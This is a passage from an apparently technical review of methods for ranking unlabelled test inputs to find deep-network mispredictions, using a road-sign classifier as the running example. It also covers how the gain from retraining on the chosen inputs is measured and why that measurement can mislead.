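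Their four case studies were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and IMDb (film reviews sorted into positive and negative). Each had two test sets, the original and a harder one with added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors, for a total of eight. Because chance during training can change how well a method seems to work, they trained 100 networks for each case study and averaged the results.

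The table gives some of the APFDs for the original test sets, in percent. Its last row gives the approximate APFD of a perfect ranking, calculated from the networks' accuracy.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 86.4 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| Maximum probability | 98.2 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| Margin | 98.2 | 86.3 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Entropy | 98.2 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 73.5 |
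| DSA | 92.5 | 76.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| LSA, per class | 87.5 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 55.8 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 48.6 | 26.5 |
| KMNC, two sections | 41.0 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Perfect ranking (approximate) | 99.6 | 95.1 | 84.6 | 91.9 |

The four softmax scores perform almost identically. On film reviews their results are exactly the same, as they must be with two classes. Weiss and Tonella ran significance tests on all 741 pairs of methods and found no significant differences within this group, but the group's lead over surprise and coverage methods was large and highly significant. The argument that inputs with spread-out probabilities are risky is therefore well supported, but DeepGini's formula is no better than the other three.

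DeepGini's score fell from 98.2% on digits (MNIST) to 70.9% on colour photographs (CIFAR-10), partly because the highest possible score was lower on the photographs. The CIFAR-10 networks were only about 69% accurate, so a perfect ranking would have scored about 84.6%. DeepGini covered about 97% of the distance from a random ranking's score to a perfect one's on MNIST, 60% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on IMDb. It therefore did worse on the harder tasks even after allowing for the lower maximum, and a method that does very well on digits may be much less useful elsewhere.

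Most coverage criteria had an APFD near 50%, which is no better than a random order. A few scored well below 50%, so reversing their rankings would have beaten a random order. Reversal turns an APFD of 26.5%, for example, into 73.5%. Sorting the film reviews from fewest to most activated neurons would have matched DeepGini. On those reviews, inputs with lower neuron coverage were evidently more likely to be mispredicted, which is the opposite of what testers assume.

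The definition of KMNC suggests how this can happen. An activation outside the training range reaches no section, so the total method puts unusual inputs late in the list. Its APFD on the corrupted digits was 29.8%. Reversing the list isn't a reliable fix, because the better order varies by dataset. In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, total neuron coverage scored 28% on one text dataset, 32% on Fashion-MNIST and 67% on photographs of house numbers, so a team can't tell which order to use without labels.

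Surprise adequacy did better than coverage but took more computation. DSA took more than 17 minutes on the MNIST test sets, while DeepGini took less than two seconds. The results of surprise adequacy also depend on how the scores are used. Some studies convert surprise into coverage by dividing the range of scores into buckets, for example 1,000, and choosing inputs that fill empty ones. Each input fills one bucket, so this method picks unsurprising inputs as well as surprising ones, and once the buckets are full it has no basis for ordering the rest. Li and colleagues used this method and found that DSA scored about 50% on every dataset where they ran it. Weiss and Tonella did better by sorting inputs by their raw scores.

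### Why adversarial images can flatter or defeat a score

Feng and colleagues included adversarial examples in their test sets, which Weiss and Tonella argue gave DeepGini an unfair advantage over methods based on activations. Many attacks search for the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong answer, and stop when they find it. If the network originally gave an image of an 80 sign a probability of 0.95 for "80", the attack may stop when "30" has 0.49 and "80" has 0.48. The resulting error has a high uncertainty score. Images of faded or snow-covered signs aren't selected for being just across the boundary between two classes.

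A later study used corrupted images instead of adversarial ones. On MNIST, DeepGini's APFD was 87.8%, compared with more than 98% in the original study's adversarial tests. The test sets' different error rates explain only a small part of this gap, because a perfect ranking of the corrupted set would have scored about 96.8%.

Adversarial images can also have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues built test sets that were half natural images and half adversarial ones, choosing at random among five attacks. DeepGini's APFD was 51.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.3% on house numbers, about the same as random order. The mix of attacks probably explains this. Some make the smallest change they can, but others, such as projected gradient descent, keep increasing the loss as far as the permitted change allows, which produces wrong answers with very high confidence. On a 100-class subset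 of ImageNet, DeepGini still scored 84.3% and the best method scored 85.1%. However, even a perfect ranking couldn't have reached 85.1% if more than about half of the attacked images had fooled that network.

Results on an adversarial test set depend on both the ranking method and the attack. Results on corrupted or naturally difficult photographs are more relevant to a team that wants to find errors on ordinary roads.

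### Confident errors

Uncertainty scores rank an input low if the network is confident in its answer, even when the answer is wrong. If the road-sign classifier reads a sticker-covered 80 sign as a 30 with probability 0.99, the team will probably never label that image. Such errors can be the most dangerous, because the rest of the car's software gets no warning.

*FAST* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a two-stage method that tries to lower the network's confidence on inputs it gets confidently wrong. It builds on the observation that some neurons contribute almost nothing when the network is confidently right, but can contribute a lot when it is confidently wrong.

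1. For each class, take training inputs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. Switch off one neuron at a time in a late layer and record how far the average probability of the correct class falls. Mark the neurons that matter least for that class.
2. For each new input, note which class the network chooses, switch off the neurons marked for that class, and run the last layers again. Compute DeepGini, or any other uncertainty score, from the new probabilities.

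The second set of probabilities is used only for ranking, so the network's answer stays the same. Across eight networks on ordinary data, FAST raised the average APFD from 83.0% with DeepGini to 85.4%. On corrupted data, it raised the average from 71.2% to 73.6%. Chen and colleagues report that, for small budgets, FAST finds about 13.6% more errors than plain uncertainty scores.

Another method, nearest neighbour smoothing, blends each input's probabilities with those of similar inputs in the pool. If ten photographs that resemble the stickered sign have very mixed probabilities, the sign's probability of 0.99 falls. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this method scored 83.9% on ordinary data, an improvement about halfway between what random variation could produce and what would be useful.

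These improvements have not carried over reliably. Li and colleagues compared 22 methods for ranking whole test sets on 18 combinations of dataset and test condition, including newer transformer networks for images and text. Margin and entropy had an average rank of 5.8 (lower is better), DeepGini 6.3, nearest neighbour smoothing 6.3 and FAST 8.3. On the ImageNet subset, FAST scored 80.6% and DeepGini 86.9%. A plausible explanation is that the choice of which neurons to switch off, and how many, depends on the architecture. Poor use of FAST is an unlikely explanation, because its first author, Jialuo Chen, is also an author of the later study.

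Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, treats errors as having two different sources. A photograph may be ambiguous, lying between two classes the network knows, or it may be atypical, lying far from the training data of the class the network chose. Softmax scores handle ambiguity fairly well, but can be very confident about atypical inputs. DuFP uses activations from the next-to-last layer and estimates how densely the training inputs of each class surround the new one. From these densities it computes two scores:

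ambiguity = estimated probability of the strongest rival class / estimated probability of the chosen class

atypicality = 1 / density of the chosen class around the input

DuFP takes the logarithms of an input's ambiguity and atypicality scores, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, usually with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality. It had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 combinations and came second in the others.

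DuFP's advantage over DeepGini varies with the test inputs. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, DuFP scored 78.8% and DeepGini 77.2%, and on the ImageNet subset they scored 87.4% and 86.9%. The difference was much larger on adversarial house numbers (65.8% against 50.3%), where atypicality matters more. DuFP needs the training data and took up to 19 minutes, while DeepGini doesn't need that data and finished in under a tenth of a second. Nineteen minutes is short compared with days of labelling, but a team testing a network bought from another company may not have the training data.

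### Uncertain answers that are right

Uncertainty scores also give high priority to some inputs that the network classifies correctly. For example, a network may give a distant 80 sign a probability of 0.45 for 80, and 0.40 and 0.15 for two other classes. The sign goes to the top of the list, and the team pays to label it even though the network's prediction was correct.

Even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate, many of the selected inputs can be predicted correctly. Suppose the 200 most uncertain photographs all have a top probability of about 0.5. The network classifies about half of them correctly, so the team finds around 100 mispredictions. Ranking the photographs differently using the same probabilities would not find more, and any improvement would require other information, such as the training data near each photograph.

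Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that earlier evaluations had tested selection methods only in simple scenarios. They built harder test data, including images that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. A pool can easily contain many such images. If test cars drive through a week of fog, for example, the network may become less confident about most photographs while still classifying nearly all of them correctly. A method that selects low-confidence inputs will then choose these foggy photographs ahead of clearer ones that the network got wrong.

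### Networks adapted from another network

Teams often take a network already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small labelled set from the new setting. The road-sign team might adapt a German classifier to Norwegian winters this way. It then has the original network and the fine-tuned one, and MetaSel uses both.

The idea is that inputs on which the original and fine-tuned networks behave differently lie in regions where fine-tuning has moved the boundary between classes, and errors are more likely there. MetaSel is a small neural network that estimates the chance that the fine-tuned network is wrong about an input. Its own inputs are

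- the scores that each of the two networks gives every class, before softmax, and the differences between them
- whether the two networks choose the same class
- for each network, a measure of how closely the input resembles its training data.

The scores before softmax contain more information than the final answers. Both networks may choose "80", one by a wide margin and the other by a narrow one, but comparing only the answers would not show this difference.

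MetaSel learns which patterns go with errors from labelled inputs. It uses the small set on which the network was fine-tuned, plus labelled test inputs from the original setting that resemble the new one. The added inputs provide more data and probably more errors to learn from, since a network usually makes few mistakes on inputs it has just trained on.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested it on 68 fine-tuned networks, which they made by corrupting four standard image datasets in up to seven ways and at three levels of severity. They compared it with ten other methods at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the pool. At medium severity, it improved TRC over the best rival by an average of between 28% and 33%. As with CAFD, the improvement is the share of the rival's remaining gap to a perfect score that the method closes. If the best rival had a TRC of 0.80, an improvement of 30% would bring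 it to 0.86.

MetaSel's consistency may matter more than its average gain. At medium severity and these small budgets, its TRC never fell below 0.61, while that of the strongest alternative fell below 0.3 for some networks. That alternative, which trains several copies of the network and looks for disagreement among them, came second in 43 of 92 comparisons, and a method based on neighbouring training inputs came second in 27. A team without MetaSel would have had no way to know in advance which of the two to use.

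The evidence is limited to small images with artificial corruptions. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also left out cases in which the corruption was too severe for fine-tuning to produce an accurate network, though a team might most need help finding errors in those cases. A team that has only the fine-tuned network can't use the method.

### Language models

Nearly all of these scores assume a fixed list of classes. A language model that writes a paragraph doesn't choose from a short list of answers, and it has no single probability for the answer it gives. Li and colleagues say that DuFP can't be applied directly to such systems, because the faults it would need to find are not misclassifications. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a study of classifiers that may decline to answer, reports that researchers don't agree on how to turn the probabilities of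 a sequence of words into one confidence score, even when the task is to choose a class. Small changes to the examples in a prompt can also have larger effects than the ones a study is trying to measure.

One substitute is semantic entropy. The tester asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers to a question about Australia's capital amount to "Canberra" and three to "Sydney", the semantic entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.61. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses this score to allocate a small number of labels, 70 in one set of tests, though its goal is to estimate a model's performance, not to collect errors. Like DeepGini, semantic entropy misses errors the model makes confidently. If the model answers "Sydney" all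 ten times, the score is zero.

A classifier normally gives the same answer to the same photograph every time, but a language model may answer a prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row, so a benchmark that samples each prompt only a few times will miss many such failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes the prompts with no failures so far and ranks them for further runs, using the results of the first few runs and numerical representations of the prompts. Among prompts with identical records, information from the prompt itself helped predict which ones would fail later. This ranking saves computing time on repeated runs, whereas the road-sign team's ranking saves labels.

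## What it means for chosen inputs to improve a model

A ranking gives the team a list of images to label. Whether training on those images helps is a separate measurement, and researchers have made it in ways that can give different answers. Retraining value is the model's accuracy after retraining minus its accuracy before, both measured on the same held-out set:

retraining value(S) = acc(M′, H) − acc(M, H)

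As before, M is the original network, M′ is the retrained one and S is the set of chosen inputs. H is the held-out set, labelled data that the team did not use to choose inputs or to train the network. Suppose the road-sign team has 5,000 such photographs, and retraining raises its classifier's accuracy on them from 95.0% to 95.6%. The retraining value of its 200 labels is then 0.6 percentage points, or 30 more photographs classified correctly.

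Retraining might correct a model's answers on 30 photographs and break none, or correct 130 and break 100. Accuracy rises by the same amount in both cases. The second outcome is worse for a team that fears regressions, and it is also weaker evidence that retraining improved the model. If each of the 230 changed answers were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a net gain of 30 or more would occur about 3% of the time.

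Zhang and colleagues use the pool minus the chosen inputs as H, so each selection method is evaluated on different inputs. In the road-sign pool, a method that finds 120 of the 500 errors leaves 380 among the remaining 9,800 photographs, while random choice leaves about 490. If retraining then corrected a fifth of the remaining errors in both cases, the gains would be 0.8 and 1.0 points, and the method that found more errors would show the smaller gain. The effect is largest for accurate networks. In the study, distance-based surprise adequacy picked out about 60 of the best digit reader's 132 mispredictions, leaving little more than half of them for retraining to correct. Weiss and Tonella avoided this by splitting each test set in two beforehand, choosing inputs from one part and measuring accuracy on the other.

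### Accuracy on which data

The formula measures a gain in clean accuracy if H contains ordinary photographs, and a gain in robust accuracy if it contains adversarial examples. If the team has moved a classifier from Germany to Norway and H contains Norwegian winter photographs, the formula measures a gain in accuracy under distribution shift. *Robust Active Learning* (2021) treats clean performance and robustness as separate qualities, and notes that a team can retrain on either the selected inputs or adversarial examples made from them.

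These gains can have opposite signs. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, retrained 71,280 networks on images and text and tested them on the original and new kinds of data. The new image data included rotated, brightened and adversarial pictures. When all the new data was shifted and the labelling budget was 10% of the pool, retraining on the chosen inputs alone raised accuracy on new data by an average of 48.46 points but lowered accuracy on the original data by 29.84 points, a loss that testing only on new data would miss.

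Robust accuracy is also complicated to measure because attackers design adversarial examples against a particular network. Retraining may teach the network to resist a fixed set of these examples but leave it vulnerable to new ones, so a stricter test would generate new examples against the retrained network.

### Retraining with or without the old data

Researchers retrain in two ways. Type I retraining uses only the chosen inputs, and type II adds them to the old training data. The road-sign team would retrain on 200 photographs with type I and 39,410 with type II.

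With batches of 128 images, five passes over the 200 new photographs (type I) change the weights about ten times, while five passes over the combined set (type II) change them about 1,500 times. Roughly half the type II batches would contain none of the new photographs. Type I therefore fits the model to the new images without any old ones to help it keep its earlier answers, while type II preserves those answers but gives the new images less influence.

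The results of Hu et al. fit this description. On the original data, type II did better in 512 of 550 comparisons. On the new data, type I did better in only 153 of 550. It led on average only when at least 80% of the new data was shifted, and then by up to 4.28 points. Hu and colleagues recommend type II in general, which seems right for any team whose classifier will still receive inputs like the original data.

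Zhang and colleagues followed that advice for handwritten digits and film reviews, and compared the two types on steering angles and Android apps. For steering angles, "accuracy" is 1 minus the root-mean-square error, which measures typical error size. The table gives the gain in points, averaged over all the selection methods they could apply and budgets of 50 to 200 labels.

| Data | Type I | Type II |
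|---|---|---|
| Steering angles, all eight settings | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Steering angles, adversarial setting only | 7.9 | 27.9 |
| Steering angles, the other seven settings | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Android apps, all seven settings | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Type II was ahead by 2.06 points on steering angles. The study's highlighted summary gives 3.06, apparently by mistake, since the underlying averages are 3.72 and 1.67. The lead comes entirely from the one setting in which half the test images were adversarial. In the other seven, type I was ahead by about half a point on average, although type II won more of the individual comparisons. This is weak evidence for a general rule about images, and the much larger study by Hu and colleagues is a better reason to prefer type II for images.

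On Android apps, type I was ahead by 0.95 points and did better in 25 of 28 comparisons. But both types lowered accuracy in 15 of the 28, so doing better often meant a smaller loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the form of the data explains the result. Each app is a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features, about 99% of them zero, and changing a few can flip the network's answer, so training on new apps alone may help the network focus on the features that matter. This explanation is possible, but the study has only one dataset of this kind, and the app and steering-image experiments also use different tasks and networks.

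### Memorising the chosen images

Testing the retrained classifier on the same 200 photographs the team has just labelled would not show whether it will do better on the road. Suppose it got 120 of them wrong before retraining and gets two wrong afterwards, so that its accuracy on the set rises from 40% to 99%. A program that stored the 200 photographs with their labels and looked up the answers would score 100%, but it could not classify any new photograph.

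Rerunning a failing test can confirm the repair of an ordinary program. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, argue that rerunning the tests used to retrain a network is "not very meaningful" and may exaggerate the improvement, because the network has learned to fit those tests in particular. A colleague reading a program's code would notice if a developer had hard-coded the right parking fee for one date, but nobody can read a network's weights to see whether it has learned about snow or about 120 particular photographs. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring robust accuracy on a separate validation set, supplied by users or generated by another technique, before and after retraining.

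Making sure the training and held-out sets share no files may not be enough. A test car photographs the same sign many times as it passes, so one frame can end up in the training set and the next in the held-out set. The team should split its data by physical sign.

### How DeepGD's authors measured improvement

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether DeepGD, their method that combines uncertainty with diversity, also picks good images for retraining. For each of six pairs of network and dataset, they chose 300 images from the test set, added them to the training data and retrained the network (type II). They measured accuracy on two sets.

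One evaluation set was the whole original test set, including the 300 chosen images. If the network had mispredicted all 300 and then memorised them, it would gain 3 percentage points of accuracy on a test set of 10,000 without improving on any other image. The table lists this maximum gain from memorisation beside the reported gains.

| Network and data | DeepGD's reported gain | Most that memorising 300 images could add |
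|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, handwritten digits | 11.10 | 3.00 |
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 9.26 | 3.00 |
| LeNet4, clothing | 4.17 | 3.00 |
| 12-layer network, Cifar-10 | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| ResNet20, Cifar-10 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| LeNet5, house numbers | 1.24 | 1.15 |

Memorising must contribute less than this, since the network already got some of the 300 images right. It could still account for much of the gain in the last three rows, but it can't account for most of the gain on digits.

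Aghababaeyan and colleagues recognised the problem and regarded their other test set as fairer, because it contained none of the images used for retraining. They made it by shearing, rotating, zooming, blurring and changing the brightness of every image in the original test set, including the 300 chosen for retraining. So 1,500 of the 50,000 altered digits, for example, are versions of images the network has just trained on. A network trained on a smudged 7 will probably do better on a slightly rotated version of it than on an unfamiliar digit.

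All the compared methods benefited from this leak, but not necessarily equally. If one method's 300 images include 180 mispredictions and another's include 120, perfect memorisation alone gives gains of 1.8 and 1.2 points on a test set of 10,000. The design therefore favours methods that find many errors, and would make error-finding look useful for retraining even if it weren't. Testing on the remainder of the pool, as Zhang and colleagues did, has the opposite bias. A simple remedy for both biases is to remove every image that any method chose, along with its altered copies, and test all the retrained networks on the rest.

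Extra training is another likely explanation for the large gains on digits. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately undertrained some of their networks to leave room for improvement, and their digit networks started at 84.5% and 87.85%. More passes over the original 60,000 training images would probably have helped such networks without any new labels. With LeNet1, the four selection methods, each choosing 300 images, gained between 10.39 and 11.10 points. Retraining on all 10,000 test images and then testing on those same images also gained 11.10 points. If the other 9,700 images added nothing, which 300 a method chose can't have mattered much. Retraining a network on the old data alone would have shown how much of the gain came from extra training, but the comparison included neither this control nor a random choice of 300 images.

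### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing a selection method with a random baseline, in which the network is retrained in the same way on the same number of randomly chosen inputs, shows whether the method works better than chance. In Weiss and Tonella's experiments, digit classifiers scored 93.68% on a test set that included corrupted images, and retraining on randomly chosen inputs raised this to 95.52%. Retraining on inputs chosen by one neuron coverage criterion, which favours inputs that push neurons outside their training range, raised it to only 94.47%. That is 0.79 points better than no retraining but 1.05 points worse than random choice.

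Methods for choosing inputs often improve a model little more than random selection does. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that set aside 10% of each collection of adversarial images for evaluation and ranked the other 90%. Random selection sometimes improved the network more than any of the ranking methods did, and retraining sometimes lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that selecting adversarial examples by the network's loss and selecting them at random from the same set gave similar gains in robust accuracy.

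Chance also affects retraining itself, for example through the order of the images, so each comparison needs several runs. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, repeated fine-tuning five times for every combination of method, network and budget, and their experiments took about 61 days. Zhang and colleagues ran methods with a random element three times but ran DeepGini, entropy and surprise adequacy only once, because these always choose the same inputs. Retraining on the same inputs can produce different networks, so small differences involving these methods may be noise.

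The methods must also have equal budgets and the same retraining procedure. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier work on surprise adequacy used type I while the DeepGini paper used type II, so their published gains aren't comparable. The number of passes matters too. Five passes were enough for digits, but with budgets of 3% and 5%, networks for colour photographs did clearly worse after five passes than after ten. Comparisons also need more than one budget, because the ranking of methods can change with it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one diversity criterion rose from last place to first as the budget grew from 50 labels to 200.

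Finally, the network needs room to improve. On ordinary digits, Weiss and Tonella's networks scored 99.15% before and after retraining on random inputs, so no method could have gained more than 0.85 points. Some researchers, including Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, report the gain as a share of the largest gain available. Their method's share averaged 38% on ImageNet. This measure makes it easier to compare networks with different amounts of room, but it doesn't show how many points each gained. In the DeepGD experiments, the largest available gain on the original test set was 16.36 points for one Cifar-10 network and 1.25 for house numbers, so a 38% share would mean about 6 points for the first and half a point for the second.

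Undertraining a network leaves it room to improve, but extra training on the old data can then produce that improvement. Testing on shifted data is a better way to leave room for improvement. The digit classifiers that could barely improve on ordinary digits still got more than 6% of the harder test set wrong.

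## The argument that mispredicted inputs are the best ones to retrain on

Zhang and colleagues sum up the thinking behind DeepGini by saying that uncertain inputs "can be fault-revealing and therefore enhance the model by retraining". The word "therefore" covers several steps, which papers seldom spell out:

1. A misprediction marks something the network has not learned.
2. Training on that input with its correct label teaches the missing thing.
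3. What the network learns carries over to other inputs.
4. The network loses nothing else in the process.
5. So a set with more mispredictions improves the network more.

Experiments that compare whole selection methods have had mixed results, and they can't show which step of the argument held or failed. Separate evidence exists on each step, and the mathematics of a single training update is relevant to all of them.

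### What one training step does to other inputs

Let z be a photograph that the team trains on and z′ a photograph that the classifier meets later. The same weights produce the answers for both, so a step that changes the answer for z usually changes the answer for z′ too. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived the size of this effect. Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on z, which has one number per weight. Training moves the weights by −η × g(z), where η is the step size. The loss on z′ then changes by about this movement multiplied by its own gradient:

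change in loss on z′ ≈ −η × g(z) · g(z′)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Training on z lowers the loss on z′ if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. The formula ignores terms of order η², so it works best for small steps. Pruthi and colleagues compared the predicted and true changes in loss while training a digit classifier, using 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978.

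In a single-layer softmax classifier, the dot product splits into two factors. Write x for an image's list of pixel values, p for its output probabilities, and y for a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Then

g(z) · g(z′) = [(p − y) · (p′ − y′)] × [x · x′]

The left bracket compares the network's errors on the two images, and the right bracket compares the images. In a deep network, each fully connected layer contributes a product of the same form, with activations in place of pixels.

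Suppose the road-sign team trains on a photograph of a snowy 80 km/h sign to which the classifier gave probabilities of 0.70 for "50 km/h", 0.20 for "80 km/h" and 0.10 for "no overtaking". The error, p − y, is (0.70, −0.80, 0.10). The table shows the left bracket for three other photographs.

| Other photograph | Probabilities (50, 80, no overtaking) | p′ − y′ | Left bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another snowy 80, misread as a 50 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, −0.60, 0.10 | 0.84 |
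| A clear 80, read correctly | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.02, −0.03, 0.01 | 0.04 |
| A snowy 50, read correctly | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.51 |

Pixel values are never negative, so the right bracket can't reverse these signs. The step improves the network on the other snowy 80, hardly affects it on the clear one and makes it worse on the snowy 50.

To get the effect on everything the classifier meets in use, replace g(z′) with the average gradient over that data, ḡ:

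average fall in loss ≈ η × |g(z)| × |ḡ| × cos θ

Here |g(z)| and |ḡ| are the lengths of the two gradients and θ is the angle between them. A misprediction makes |g(z)| large. The error (0.70, −0.80, 0.10) is nearly 30 times as long as the error on the clear 80, which is why training on inputs the network already gets right with confidence achieves so little. But we can't infer the angle from the misprediction. An input with a gradient length of 10 and a cosine of 0.05 contributes half as much as one with a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.5.

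The formula is also less reliable for inputs with the largest gradients. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), the dot product overestimates the influence of some outliers with very large gradients, so some researchers use the cosine alone.

### Whether a misprediction marks something left to learn

When a classifier mispredicts an input, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct class therefore has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Every misprediction has a substantial loss that training might reduce, while a confident correct prediction has little.

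However, a model can have more to learn from some correctly classified inputs than from some mispredicted ones. If the classifier gives an 80 sign a probability of 0.48 for "80" and 0.50 for "50", it is wrong and its loss is 0.73. If it gives another 80 sign 0.45 for "80", 0.40 for "50" and 0.15 for "no overtaking", it is right but its loss is 0.80. Training therefore makes a larger correction for the second sign, even though only the first is a test error.

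Retraining can't always reduce the loss on a mispredicted input. If half of people read a handwritten digit as a 4 and half as a 9, a network that gives each reading a probability of 0.5 can't lower its expected loss on that digit, but its prediction will still disagree with the human label about half the time. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores for 4 and 9 is (−0.5, 0.5) when the label is 4 and (0.5, −0.5) when it is 9. Both gradients are large, but they cancel out over many such digits. Uncertainty scores rank these images near the top, so a team could spend much of its budget on mispredictions that don't improve the network.

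### Whether the label teaches the right thing

Networks can learn almost any label people give them. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of Cifar-10's training images to the most plausible wrong class, and their network still reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set, wrong labels included. The network should have no trouble learning 200 correct labels. But it learned the wrong labels just as readily, and its accuracy on test images fell from 93.4% to 87.0%.

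Wrong labels also tend to produce large gradients. Pruthi and colleagues ranked the training images by the dot product of each image's gradient with itself, summed over several saved versions of the network. The first fifth of the list contained more than 80% of the wrongly labelled images, so more than 40% of the images in that fifth had wrong labels, compared with 10% of the whole set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cautions that using only a few saved versions can make such influence estimates less accurate, but this ranking still found most of the wrong labels.

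A method that seeks out high losses can therefore fill the training batches with mislabelled examples. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), a workshop paper, added 10% random label noise to three image datasets. The highest-loss images were overwhelmingly mislabelled, and training on them gave much worse results than training on random images. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, also found that favouring high-loss examples worked less well on noisy and corrupted data.

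These results apply only partly to test-input prioritisation. The methods in those experiments use the labels to choose inputs, and a wrong label raises the loss. The road-sign team chooses its photographs before anyone has labelled them, so typing mistakes in the labels can't affect its ranking. But the ranking does favour blurred, distant and half-hidden signs, which labellers probably get wrong more often.

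The full version of the workshop paper, by Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, gives a way to tell useful high losses from useless ones. They wanted the training input that would most reduce the loss on separate data. Using Bayes' rule, they showed that this input has the largest gap between two losses:

reducible loss(z) = loss of the current network on z − loss on z after also training on the separate data

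In practice they replace the second term with the loss of a small helper network trained only on the separate data. The numbers below are invented to show how the subtraction works.

| Photograph | Network's loss | Helper's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 80, read correctly | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Snowy 80, misread as a 50 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.39 |
| Clear 80 that someone labelled 50 by mistake | 3.91 | 3.51 | 0.40 |
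| Home-made sign outside a farm | 2.30 | 2.12 | 0.18 |

Only the snowy 80 sign is worth much for retraining. The mislabelled sign has the highest loss, but most of that loss is irreducible because the helper can't predict its label either. The farm sign is labelled correctly, but nothing in the separate data resembles it.

Clothing-1M contains over a million web images, many of them mislabelled. Training on examples chosen by reducible loss reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than training in random order, and final accuracy was 2 points higher. The helper in those runs was only 62% accurate. The road-sign team can't rank its pool this way because both losses require the label, but the result is still good evidence that high loss alone is a poor guide to which inputs are worth training on.

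### Test images that lose their meaning

Some testing tools make their own inputs by altering ordinary images until the network gets them wrong. The altered image keeps the original's label, which becomes false if, for example, the tool smears away the 8 on an 80 sign. In *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) compared five such tools, including their own, DeepWalk, which uses a generative model to change things like a dog's posture while trying to keep it recognisable as a dog. For each tool, they retrained an ImageNet classifier on the mispredicted images the tool found and measured its accuracy on test images.

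| Images added in retraining | Number of mispredicted images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0 | 76.15% |
| DeepWalk, all | 19,679 | 83.28% |
| DeepWalk, random subset | about 7,000 | 80.75% |
| DeepHunter | 7,455 | 78.86% |
| TensorFuzz | 783 | 78.32% |
| DeepSmart | 3,963 | 72.90% |
| DeepTest | 614 | 72.16% |

The number of mispredictions a method finds is a poor guide to the gain from retraining on them. DeepSmart found five times as many as TensorFuzz, yet the network lost more than 3 points when retrained on DeepSmart's and gained more than 2 when retrained on TensorFuzz's. DeepHunter and the DeepWalk subset had similar numbers of mispredictions, but their gains were 2.7 and 4.6 points.

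Yuan and colleagues say the losses occurred because DeepSmart, which alters one region of an image at a time, can break up objects, and because DeepTest distorts some images beyond recognition. This explanation fits DeepTest, whose images scored worst on two standard measures of resemblance to real images. It fits DeepSmart less well, since its images scored better on both measures than those from DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, which helped the network. The measures average over many images, so they could miss a minority with badly wrong labels, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened.

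Some of the mispredicted inputs were not valid images. In one test on Cifar-10, DeepHunter's total number of mispredictions fell from 18,371 to 7,446 after Yuan and colleagues excluded images with pixel values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255. A team that labels photographs from its own cars avoids both problems, though it can still collect photographs too dark or blurred to label reliably.

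### Whether the lesson carries over

The cluster experiments described earlier support this step, since retraining on part of a cluster usually corrected most of the rest.

How much training on one input helps with others depends on how long the network has trained. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, froze networks at different stages of training and checked whether the gradients for pairs of images had a positive dot product, meaning that a step on one image would help with the other. At the start, a step on one image helped only with images of the same class. Later it often helped with other classes too. Once the networks began to overfit, the benefit fell towards zero, even for images of the same class. The pattern was the same when neither image came from the training set.

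This is a problem for retraining, which starts where the original training stopped. If that training went on too long, a step on one snowy 80 may do little for the next one. But Fort and colleagues took both images in each pair from the same dataset, and the network may still have general lessons to learn from photographs from a new setting. They also found that the benefit shrinks as the images become less alike, and disappears on average beyond a certain distance. High learning rates shorten that distance.

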